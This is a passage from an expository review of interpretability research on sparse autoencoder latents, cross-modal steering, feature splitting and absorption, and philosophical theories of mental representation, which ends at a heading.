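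Models that process photographs as well as text give a less unified picture. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on four such models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. These models place images and captions in a common space, where a picture should lie near a caption that describes it. For each latent, the team calculated a modality score:

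modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A latent that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on text scores 0, and one that is equally active on both scores 0.5. In all four models, most latents scored close to 0 or 1. Giving more weight to the most active latents made the pattern even stronger.

The set of most active latents doesn't seem to be an accident of training. In one comparison on SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) accounted for about 99 per cent of all activity, and these were nearly the same each time the team retrained the SAE from a different random start. The most active latents also stayed much the same when the ratio of images to text in the training data changed from 5:1 to 1:5.

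If image latents and text latents are separate, something must link them, or the model couldn't match pictures with captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure the links with a bridge score. For latent i on the image side and latent j on the text side, it is

Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(text)] × (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ)

Here E is the average over matching images and captions, z is a latent's activation and **d** is its direction. The score is high if the two latents tend to be active on matching pairs and have similar directions. For example, an image latent for surfboards has high scores with several text latents for related descriptions.

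Models such as CLIP compare an image with a caption by taking the dot product of their embeddings. An SAE approximates each embedding as a sum of latent directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of latents, and the bridge score is the average of that term. The score therefore measures how much a pair of latents contributes to the match, as far as the SAE's reconstruction is accurate. By this measure, the surfboard latents contribute to the match as well as firing together, although the team did not change one latent to see what happened to the match.

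Many latents that fire for only one modality have directions that barely distinguish images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to how an SAE selects which latents stay active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pictures of surfboards give a latent a value of 0.30 and captions about surfboards give it 0.25. If only values above 0.28 stay active, the latent fires on the pictures and never on the captions. Its modality score is then 1, even though the underlying values are nearly the same. This selection effect can't explain every case, because many of the most active latents do point in directions that separate images from text.

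How researchers sort the units also matters. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated a similar ratio for each dimension of CLIP's embedding and called a dimension cross-modal if its ratio was within one standard deviation of the average. By this definition, a dimension that leans towards images can count as cross-modal if most of the others lean the same way. The paper describes cross-modal dimensions as the majority, but one of its experiments lists only 44, against 426 for images and 554 for text. Its classification is therefore weak evidence for either side.

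### Directions that steer both text and images

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested effects directly. They used UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that produce both text and images, one token at a time, with the same weights. To find a direction for happiness, they ran 100 pairs of inputs through a model and averaged the differences in its activations:

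**v** = average of (**h**⁺ − **h**⁻)

In the text pairs, **h**⁺ came from a sentence such as "a person is happy" and **h**⁻ from "a person is sad". Each image pair consisted of two edited versions of one picture. The researchers added the text direction to image-token activations and the image direction to text-token activations. Another model judged whether the output had changed as intended.

The table shows how much of the usual effect the transferred direction recovers, averaged over the three models and over early, middle and late layers. A value of 1 means that the transferred direction steers as well as one found in the same modality.

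| Concept | Text direction applied to images | Image direction applied to text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Far or near | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Most concepts carried over both ways. The values above 1 overstate the transfer, because directions found in images steered images rather poorly in Emu3.5 and Liquid, and this weak baseline raises the ratio. The researchers also chose the range of steering strengths separately for each setting, and transferred directions needed larger strengths, so a value of 1 does not mean that the two directions have equal effects at the same strength.

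Directions for left and right hardly carried over between modalities, but they seldom worked even within one, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models share the concept. The results for size are more informative. A direction found in text changed the size of objects in pictures, while a direction found in pictures had only a weak effect on text. In UniAR, a direction for camera angle changed pictures cleanly, but in text it altered the probabilities of the next word without ever changing the model's choice.

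Some directions had effects related to the original concept but not identical to it. A direction from colloquial to formal language put people in more formal clothes. A direction from English to French sentences added mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and a vintage car to the pictures. "Things associated with France" describes that direction better than "French language", which is too narrow. Like CLIP's neuron for Donald Trump, it seems to represent a cluster of associations.

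Zeng and colleagues also looked at where images and text lie in UniAR's activation space. In the middle layers, the distance from the average happy image to the average happy sentence is more than ten times its distance to the average sad image. Yet the happy-minus-sad directions from images and from text have a cosine similarity of 0.47, far more than two random directions would. A simplified example with two dimensions shows how both can be true:

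| Input | Mood | Modality |
|---|---|---|
| Happy sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Sad sentence | −1 | 0 |
| Happy image | 1 | 30 |
| Sad image | −1 | 30 |

The sad and happy images are only 2 apart, while the happy image is 30 from the happy sentence. But the step from sad to happy is (2, 0) for both images and sentences, so moving in the same direction changes the mood of either.

The similarity between text and image directions only partly explains how well they carry over to the other modality. In UniAR, the text and image directions for far and near have a cosine similarity of about zero, but Zeng and colleagues show examples of each successfully steering the other modality. Across all models, the similarity of the directions had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with how well they carried over.

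### How both sets of results can hold

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "modality". Languages, ASCII art and SVG code all reach Claude as text tokens, so the "eye" latent would be text-only by Papadimitriou and colleagues' score. Everything that reaches CLIP's image network is an image, including a picture of the word "spider", so the Spider-Man neuron would count as image-only. The latents and neurons in these studies each fire in very different contexts, but all of a given unit's contexts would count as one modality under this score.

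The studies also examine different models and layers. CLIP has separate networks for images and text, and its training brings their final outputs together. Papadimitriou and colleagues studied those final embeddings. UniAR uses the same weights for image and text tokens, so it has more opportunity to reuse the same internal steps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, sharing between languages is greatest in the middle layers and falls towards the end, so researchers studying different layers of the same model could reach opposite conclusions.

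The SAE's training data also matter. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent both shared and language-specific structure poorly. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAE on mostly English text, though they checked that it could reconstruct activations in other languages. If it lacked latents for, say, a Turkish form of the plural, the shared latents would seem to account for more of the model's representation of the plural than they really do.

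The largest difference is in what counts as evidence. Papadimitriou and colleagues ask whether one latent fires for both images and text, and Zeng and colleagues ask whether one direction changes both. The example with two dimensions shows that the answers can differ. Suppose an SAE learns these two latents, with negative values set to zero:

- image latent = mood + modality − 30
- text latent = mood − modality

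The image latent is 1 for the happy image and 0 for the other three inputs. The text latent is 1 for the happy sentence and 0 for the rest. Adding (2, 0) to a sad input in either modality turns on the latent for that modality. The network has a mood direction that works in both modalities, and the dictionary splits it between two latents.

Researchers could check whether this happens in a real model by training an SAE on UniAR. They would choose an image latent and a text latent that have a high bridge score and directions that barely separate images from text, then add the image latent's direction to text tokens. If a latent that fires only on pictures of surfboards made the model write about surfboards, the two latents would express one feature, even though neither fires in both contexts. If the text did not change, the latents might be linked only because surfboards appear in both photographs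 and their captions.

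## Deciding between one broad feature and several narrow ones

The number of features a unit represents can depend on how broadly an investigator describes those features, even when the investigator knows which inputs make the unit fire and what the unit does. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs. The unit represents one feature if the investigator thinks in terms of mammals, and two if they think in terms of species.

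Testing the unit on new inputs can partly settle whether it represents "mammal" or "cat or dog", since only a mammal feature should also fire on horses and whales. But if the unit fires on every mammal, these tests can't distinguish "mammal" from a complete list of mammal species, because both descriptions cover the same photographs. The investigator needs some other reason to prefer one description.

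### Measuring selectivity without fixing the level

Dravid and colleagues asked whether neurons become more selective as models grow. There is no agreed definition of a neuron with a single feature, so they used proxy measures and compared "Rosetta Neurons", which have a close counterpart in an independently trained model, with the remaining neurons. To find the Rosetta Neurons, they ran the same inputs through two models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. A pair qualifies if each neuron is the other's best match.

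For image models, GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where it fired, and judged whether a single visual feature explained them. As models in the OpenCLIP family grew, the share of neurons that passed rose among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. For language models, the measure was the excess kurtosis of the similarities between a neuron's output weights and every token's vector, which is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. The average rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

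The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by about 60 per cent. The DINOv3 family of image models did not follow this trend.

Comparing two groups of neurons partly avoids the question of how broad a single feature can be, because a judge that defines features too broadly does so for both groups. When GPT-5.4 was shown more images per neuron, fewer neurons passed, but the gap between the groups stayed about the same. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than the share of neurons that passed.

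Selectivity measures such as kurtosis may not distinguish a neuron with one feature from a neuron with narrow features. A neuron that promotes two unrelated words can still have high kurtosis, while a neuron for all mammals may score lower than one for cats because the mammal neuron promotes many more words. Dravid and colleagues found that in larger Pythia models, Rosetta Neurons fired more on specialised text such as code and mathematics. Some of the rise in measured selectivity may therefore come from narrower features rather than from less mixing of unrelated features in each neuron.

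Other measures use a set of labels that determines how broad a feature can be. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active neurons for each label and counted the neurons that appeared on every list. In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was about 38 per cent for four parts of speech and 9 per cent for 14 categories of encyclopedia entry. A neuron that fires on every word would count as shared by all four parts of speech, although the single label "word" describes it well. The second figure is lower partly because a neuron has to appear on 14 lists to count, rather than four.

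Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, conclude that polysemanticity is always relative to a chosen vocabulary. They treat the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. They cite a 2026 argument by Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, detects a shape that cats and cars share. If that shape can also explain the neuron's responses to whiskers and furry legs, 4e:55 has one feature in a vocabulary of shapes and two in a vocabulary of objects. But since any set of inputs qualifies as a concept, including "dice or poetry", the framework can measure how far a unit departs from a human concept but can't determine which vocabulary to use.

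### Splitting and absorption as sets of inputs

Choosing a level becomes a practical problem with SAEs because larger dictionaries contain narrower latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount an early example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

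Zhang and colleagues define it in terms of sets. Let A be the set of inputs on which the broad latent fires, and B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ the sets on which the narrower latents in the larger dictionary fire. The broad latent has split if

A ≈ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ  and  Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ ≈ ∅ whenever i ≠ j

In words, the narrow latents together cover about the same inputs as the broad one, and hardly ever fire together.

Feature absorption leaves the broad latent in place but with gaps. Let P be the set of inputs with a broad property, such as tokens that start with S, and let C be a smaller set inside it, such as forms of the word "short". If A is now the set of inputs on which the latent for P fires, absorption requires that

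C ∖ A has a probability above zero

so the latent misses some inputs in C, although all of them have the broad property.

This condition alone would count any gap in the latent's coverage. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, who named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* (2024), also require that another latent supply the missing information. In 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the gaps that another latent covered, but at only 0.15 with all gaps.

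### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction **f**₁ and "short" by a direction **f**₂, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "snake" contains **f**₁, and the activation for "short" is **f**₁ + **f**₂. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

| Dictionary | Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" |
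|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | **f**₁ | **f**₂ | Latent 1 | Latents 1 and 2 |
| With absorption | **f**₁ | **f**₁ + **f**₂ | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |

An SAE's training penalises the sum of its latents' activations. For "short", that sum is 2 without absorption and 1 with it, so training favours absorption even though latent 1 no longer fires on every word that starts with S. If the SAE keeps all its directions at length one, latent 2 has to fire at √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than 2.

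Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If both features occur together with probability p₁₁, and the broad one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected sum of the two activations is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The sum falls as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. In a simulation with four features, p₁₁ was 0.05 and p₁₀ was 0.20, so complete absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The trained SAE learned the dictionary with absorption, but it recovered all four features correctly when they occurred independently.

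The narrow feature doesn't always have to imply the broad one. In another simulation, the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5 per cent of the time, and the broad latent fired at about 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. To find out whether latent 1085 also carries the first letter, they proceeded as follows:

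1. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to find the direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with it, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510.
2. They compared how strongly the latents fire. Latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does on its tokens, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.
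3. They ablated each active latent while the model named the first letter of "short". Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect.
4. They removed the S direction from latent 1085 and ablated it again. This time the effect was no longer significant.

The model's knowledge that "short" starts with S therefore passed through a latent that most people would label "short". The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in SAEs that were larger or had fewer latents active at once. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

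Splitting and absorption lead to different errors when an investigator treats each latent as one feature. In another dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase L, and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital L. Both are easy to label, but the investigator may count two features where the model has one. Ablating one latent also leaves the other intact, so the model may appear not to use the feature on half the relevant inputs.

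Absorption is harder to notice because the words a latent misses don't appear among its strongest examples. Someone who notices the gap might conclude that the model doesn't represent "short" as starting with S, or might reject a good description because of one exception. Chanin and colleagues worry most about detectors for behaviour such as deception. If some kind of deception has its own latent, a general deception latent may stay inactive when that kind occurs.

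A narrow feature also doesn't always fit entirely inside a broad one. In one dictionary that Zhang and colleagues examined, the latent for S misses 682 tokens that start with S. Of these, 306 activate a latent for the fragment "st", which also fires on "estanding". Nearly all the absorbing latents they found overlap only partly with the broad latent, and about half of the tokens they fire on start with a different letter. An investigator who looks for absorbed cases only among latents with a narrower label would miss many of them.

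### Latents built from other latents

A larger dictionary can combine features as well as split them, so its narrower latents are not necessarily indivisible parts of broad features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that two fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so that only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents, even if the network treats colour and shape independently.

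Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE learned to rebuild each latent's direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R.

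GPT-4o-mini then received descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, so they are not just a product of training the meta-SAE.

This is good evidence that many latents have related parts, but the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The Einstein latent's list of parts therefore leaves out much of what distinguishes it from other latents. The study also did not test whether the network ever uses the parts separately, and a direction can be written as a sum even if it doesn't.

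In a second experiment, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that small dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarse. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information. Others improved it, which means they added information the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. The researchers conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

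### Keeping broad and narrow latents together

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to preserve several levels in one dictionary. Like Russian dolls, the dictionary contains smaller ones. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the total error

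‖**x** − **x̂**₁‖² + ‖**x** − **x̂**₂‖² + … + ‖**x** − **x̂**₅‖²

where **x̂**₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and **x̂**₅ the one from the largest.

The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". Its squared error on "short" is 1 if the S latent fires, because it misses only **f**₂, and 2 if the S latent stays inactive because a later latent has absorbed its role, since it then reconstructs nothing. The extra error outweighs the reduction in activity unless the sparsity penalty is very strong.

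The method worked well on Gemma 2 2B compared with a standard BatchTopK SAE. Both had an average of 40 latents active at once.

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training a Matryoshka SAE took about 50 per cent longer than training a standard one. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on them.

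Researchers have since adopted the method more widely. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models use a Matryoshka loss. However, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs reduce "hard" absorption, in which a latent is off, but remain susceptible to a "soft" form. One of Chanin and colleagues' simulations may illustrate the soft form, since the broad latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. A test that only checks whether a latent is on would miss such a drop.

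Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another training run, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that earlier hierarchical SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs, don't indicate which narrow latents belong to which broad one. The researcher chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the method produces several levels but doesn't select among them.

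### Four rules for choosing a level

One possible rule is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest total description. The total has to cover the latents themselves, which of them fire, and corrections for whatever they leave out. Suppose an investigator has to choose between one latent for punctuation marks and three latents for commas, full stops and question marks, which are equally common. With invented costs, the totals in bits are:

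| Part of the description | One broad latent | Three narrow latents |
|---|---|---|
| The latents, at 100 bits each | 100 | 300 |
| Which latent fires, for each mark | 0 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 |
| Corrections, for each mark | 6 | 2 |
| **Total for a text with 50 marks** | **400** | **480** |
| **Total for a text with 1,000 marks** | **6,100** | **3,900** |

The broad latent needs larger corrections because it doesn't specify which mark is present. The narrow latents give a shorter description once a text has more than 83 marks, because they save 2.4 bits per mark while the two extra latents add 200 bits. The best level therefore depends on how much text the investigator wants to describe and how much detail they need. If only the presence of punctuation matters, neither dictionary needs corrections, and the broad latent gives the shorter description for a text of any length.

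When the comma latent fires, a punctuation latent is certain to fire too, so recording that under this rule takes no extra bits, whereas a sparsity penalty counts it in full. Keeping all four latents therefore adds only 100 bits to the total for the three narrow ones. That can be worthwhile if later layers treat all punctuation alike. Suppose each link from a latent to a later use takes 20 bits to describe. With three such uses, the narrow latents need nine links, or 180 bits. The broad latent needs three links, or 60 bits, plus its own 100 bits, for a total of 160.

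Another rule is to choose the description that best predicts new inputs, as in the cutlery example. This favours separate latents for colours and shapes over one latent per combination. If the training data contained no blue triangles, the separate latents could still describe one, but a dictionary with one latent per combination would have no latent for it. The rule doesn't help when two descriptions make identical predictions, as "mammal" and the full list of mammal species do.

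In that case, the investigator can test whether the contexts have the same causal role. "Mammal" is the better description if later layers respond the same way whichever mammal activates the unit, while the list is better if they respond differently to each species. The answer may vary between the parts of the network that use the unit. For example, one part might use only the presence of an animal in a picture, while another distinguishes breeds. Similarly, only one of the two latents for green mattered to a question about grass.

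Finally, an investigator can choose the level of generality most useful for a task. Dravid and colleagues used single neurons to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in six languages. A Rosetta Neuron for JavaScript had an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, apparently because it responds to web programming more broadly. Web programming may be a good feature, but it is too broad for this task.

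The most useful dictionary size also depends on the method. Fereidouni and colleagues removed a concept more precisely with a dictionary of 65,000 latents than with one of 16,000, but Bussmann and colleagues found that standard SAEs often did worse on their tests as the dictionary grew. The difference probably arises because Fereidouni and colleagues' removal method can adjust every latent in the layer, while one of Bussmann and colleagues' main tests relies on the single most relevant latent. Splitting a concept among several latents harms a method that uses only one of them much more than a method that uses them all.

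These rules can give different answers for the same latents. The description "starts with L" wrongly predicts that latent 7112, which fires on lowercase letters, will fire on "London", so two narrow descriptions predict new inputs better than one broad one. But when the model has to name a word's first letter, the correct answer is the same for "London" and "lantern". If ablating each latent weakens that answer in the same way, the latents are better treated as one feature under the rule about causal roles. A different task, such as deciding whether a word begins a sentence, could lead to the opposite conclusion. Chanin and colleagues accept that either a single latent or a pair may be more useful, depending on the context.

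### When several levels are correct at once

The investigator may not have to choose. A comma is both a comma and a punctuation mark, and a network may use both facts. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for such broad and narrow levels without using human labels. For each latent, they looked for the smallest other latent that covered at least 70 per cent of its tokens. When this broader latent was fairly specific, firing on under 1 per cent of all tokens, the pair was a category and one of its members about 70 per cent of the time. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN came under one for news media.

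The levels don't form a neat tree, however. Of 58,104 tested pairs of nested categories, such as words starting with "st" and words starting with "s", only 0.8 per cent had latents that were nested in the same way. In 39 per cent, both categories had the same latent. Latents for the days of the week often lay outside the latent for time. Even if several levels are correct, they may not be the ones people would choose.

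Accepting features at several levels of generality weakens the idea that features are the basic units of a network. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. If "comma" and "punctuation mark" are both correct choices, the set is not unique. If the set includes both, its features are not independent building blocks, because every comma is a punctuation mark. The working definition of Elhage and colleagues has the same problem, since a sufficiently large network might reliably dedicate one neuron to mammals and another to cats.

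The number of features in a network is meaningful only at a specified level of detail. A dictionary with 30 million latents doesn't show that a model has 30 million features, and someone who checks every latent for signs of deception hasn't checked everything the model represents.

A defender of basic units could reply that only the levels the network uses should count. This would rule out arbitrary groupings, and experiments on later layers could test which levels those are. But if one later computation uses "punctuation mark" and another uses "comma", both levels count. The units are then basic for a particular computation, so an investigator who reports that a neuron has one feature also needs to name the computation.

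## What a unified feature says about what the network represents

Suppose the label "mouth" correctly predicts when a latent fires and what happens when someone steers it, apart from a few exceptions. The exceptions might be mistakes by a latent that represents mouths, or correct responses by one that represents something broader. Counting them can't settle which, because the count is the same either way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and have worked on it for decades, mostly with animals and people in mind.

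### Horses, and cows on dark nights

Jerry Fodor set out the problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Somebody has a mental state that horses usually cause, and one dark night a cow causes it. The person seems to have mistaken a cow for a horse, but this is a mistake only if the state still means "horse" when a cow causes it. On the simplest theory of meaning, which Fodor calls the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Cows on dark nights are among the reliable causes, so the state means "horse or cow on a dark night". The cow fits that description, so the theory implies that the person made no mistake.

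The same reasoning applies to every other mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that the theory turns each candidate error into a correct response as soon as it occurs. Requiring causes to be reliable doesn't solve the problem. *Covariance II*, a book chapter on Fodor's theory, points out that someone may regularly mistake shrews for mice. Even a single confusion becomes reliable if one describes the circumstances in enough detail.

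A related difficulty is explaining which link in a causal chain a state represents. A horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image excites nerve cells. The resulting mental state depends on every link, so a causal theory has to explain why it means "horse" and not "horse-shaped image on the retina". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* includes this among the cases such a theory must handle. A similar problem arises for language models. A latent for France fires because of tokens, which people wrote because of facts about France, and the latent tracks the tokens more closely than the country.

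*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies the disjunction problem to neural networks, where researchers often call any internal encoding of the input a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the least restrictive of three ways to use the word. Under this usage, a state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not the system can or does use that information. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would simultaneously represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture. A state also could not misrepresent anything. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach the wrong way for things, although their visual system carries as much information as anyone else's.

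However, a good theory can't remove every "or". If neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cats and cars that share no feature, its description needs an "or". The theory has to include a way to distinguish an "or" that belongs in the description from one that only adds mistakes.

### Information under normal conditions

Cows cause the state only in the dark, so one answer is to count only what happens under normal conditions. Fred Dretske developed an influential theory along these lines. In his 1981 version, a state carries the information that C is the case if

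P(C | the state occurs) = 1

as long as certain background conditions hold. If only horses cause the state in daylight, then in daylight it carries the information that a horse is present. Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske later added that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thermometer has the function of indicating temperature, even though air pressure also affects the height of the mercury. Things can fail to perform their functions, which makes room for error.

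Fodor asked why daylight should be the standard. In the dark, the state guarantees only that a horse or a cow is present, and one could just as well take darkness as the standard. Choosing daylight because the state is correct in daylight would assume the meaning that the theory set out to explain.

Dretske replied that a state gets its function during a period of learning, when a teacher makes sure that it occurs only when horses are present. Fodor objected that if a cow had turned up on a dark night just before the lessons ended, it would have caused the state too. The pupil might therefore have learned "horse or cow on a dark night", unless we appeal to what the teacher had in mind. Fodor also doubted that learning has a clear end point.

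These objections are weaker for neural networks. Training usually has a definite end, after which the weights stay fixed. If a dark cow had appeared in training and led an image classifier to answer "horse", the error would have changed the weights. But training corrects the network's output, so a middle-layer unit can keep firing for dark cows as long as other units keep the answer correct. InceptionV1's later layers make a similar correction when they separate cars from dogs. Training therefore gives the outputs a clearer function than it gives any single unit.

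Dretske himself raised another problem, using sea bacteria that need surroundings with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the mud. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. In that case the magnets have misrepresented the surroundings if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate magnetic north. The history of selection doesn't decide between these functions, because the bacteria reached the mud by following the magnetic field.

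### What later stages do with a signal

Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was near, so the slap means danger. In general, a signal represents the condition its consumer needed to do its job on the past occasions that explain why the consumer exists. Slaps made when no danger is near are still false alarms, even if they happen quite often.

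This theory can make meanings too specific. A frog's visual system produces a signal in response to small, dark, moving things, and the frog shoots out its tongue. On Millikan's theory the signal means "frog food", because the tongue's job is to provide food. But eating a fly helps the frog only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is nearby, so the signal might mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to anything that carries information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing signals with that meaning. Her reply relies on what produces the signal as well as what uses it.

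Paul Pietroski invented a case in which what causes a state differs from what makes it useful. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state caused by red things. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf this way". Pietroski objects that a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. On Karen Neander's theory, the state means red, as Pietroski thinks it should, because the theory ties meaning to what the mechanism producing the state was selected to respond to.

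A language model could easily contain a latent that fires on curly quotation marks and that later layers use to lower the probability of program code, which rarely contains them. Under Neander's approach, the latent would mean "curly quotation mark", while under Millikan's it would mean "this text is not code". An investigator who wants to predict the model's behaviour needs to know both what activates the latent and how later layers use it, and can report both without choosing a single meaning.

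Looking only at the inputs that activate a feature is not enough to show what the network represents. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, a classifier can recover a property from a network's activations even if the network doesn't represent that property.

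### Functions that come from learning

Theories of this kind usually derive functions from a history of selection or learning. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, a chance event in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of a man. These theories have the awkward implication that the copy's thoughts are about nothing, because it has no such history, even though it behaves just like the original.

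A file of random numbers could happen to match the weights of a trained model. The two networks would respond identically to every input and intervention, but only one would have been shaped by training. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that what an AI system's states are about depends partly on things outside the system. Their discussion of a credit-scoring network starts from the idea that its outputs are about risk because of its causal history. If that is right, nobody can tell what a network's states mean from its weights and activations alone. This difference in history doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what the network will do.

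Nicholas Shea's theory relaxes the link with evolution. It applies to systems that produce some outcome robustly, across different inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to survival must have stabilised that outcome, although deliberate design can also provide a function. The system must also produce the outcome using internal parts that correlate with relevant things in its environment, or whose structure mirrors them. Landau and Keren note that Shea accepts that Davidson's swamp creature has no settled meanings at first, but thinks it would acquire them by learning from feedback.

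Neural networks fit Shea's theory fairly well. Training stabilises accurate predictions, and internal states that help produce them can acquire functions. The hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors, which was never trained, could get its functions from design. Critics object that Shea's requirements are too weak, because a plant that closes its flowers in response to either temperature or light counts as minimally robust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the theory may assign overly specific meanings, as Millikan's does.

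When a latent fires on the wrong input, the error may be in the dictionary rather than in the network, a problem that none of these theories was designed to handle. Researchers train the dictionary only after the network has finished learning, and the network never uses the threshold above which a latent counts as active. A claim about what the network represents therefore has to be about the activity that the latent stands for, and an investigator needs to check what the network does with that activity.

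### Fodor's own answer

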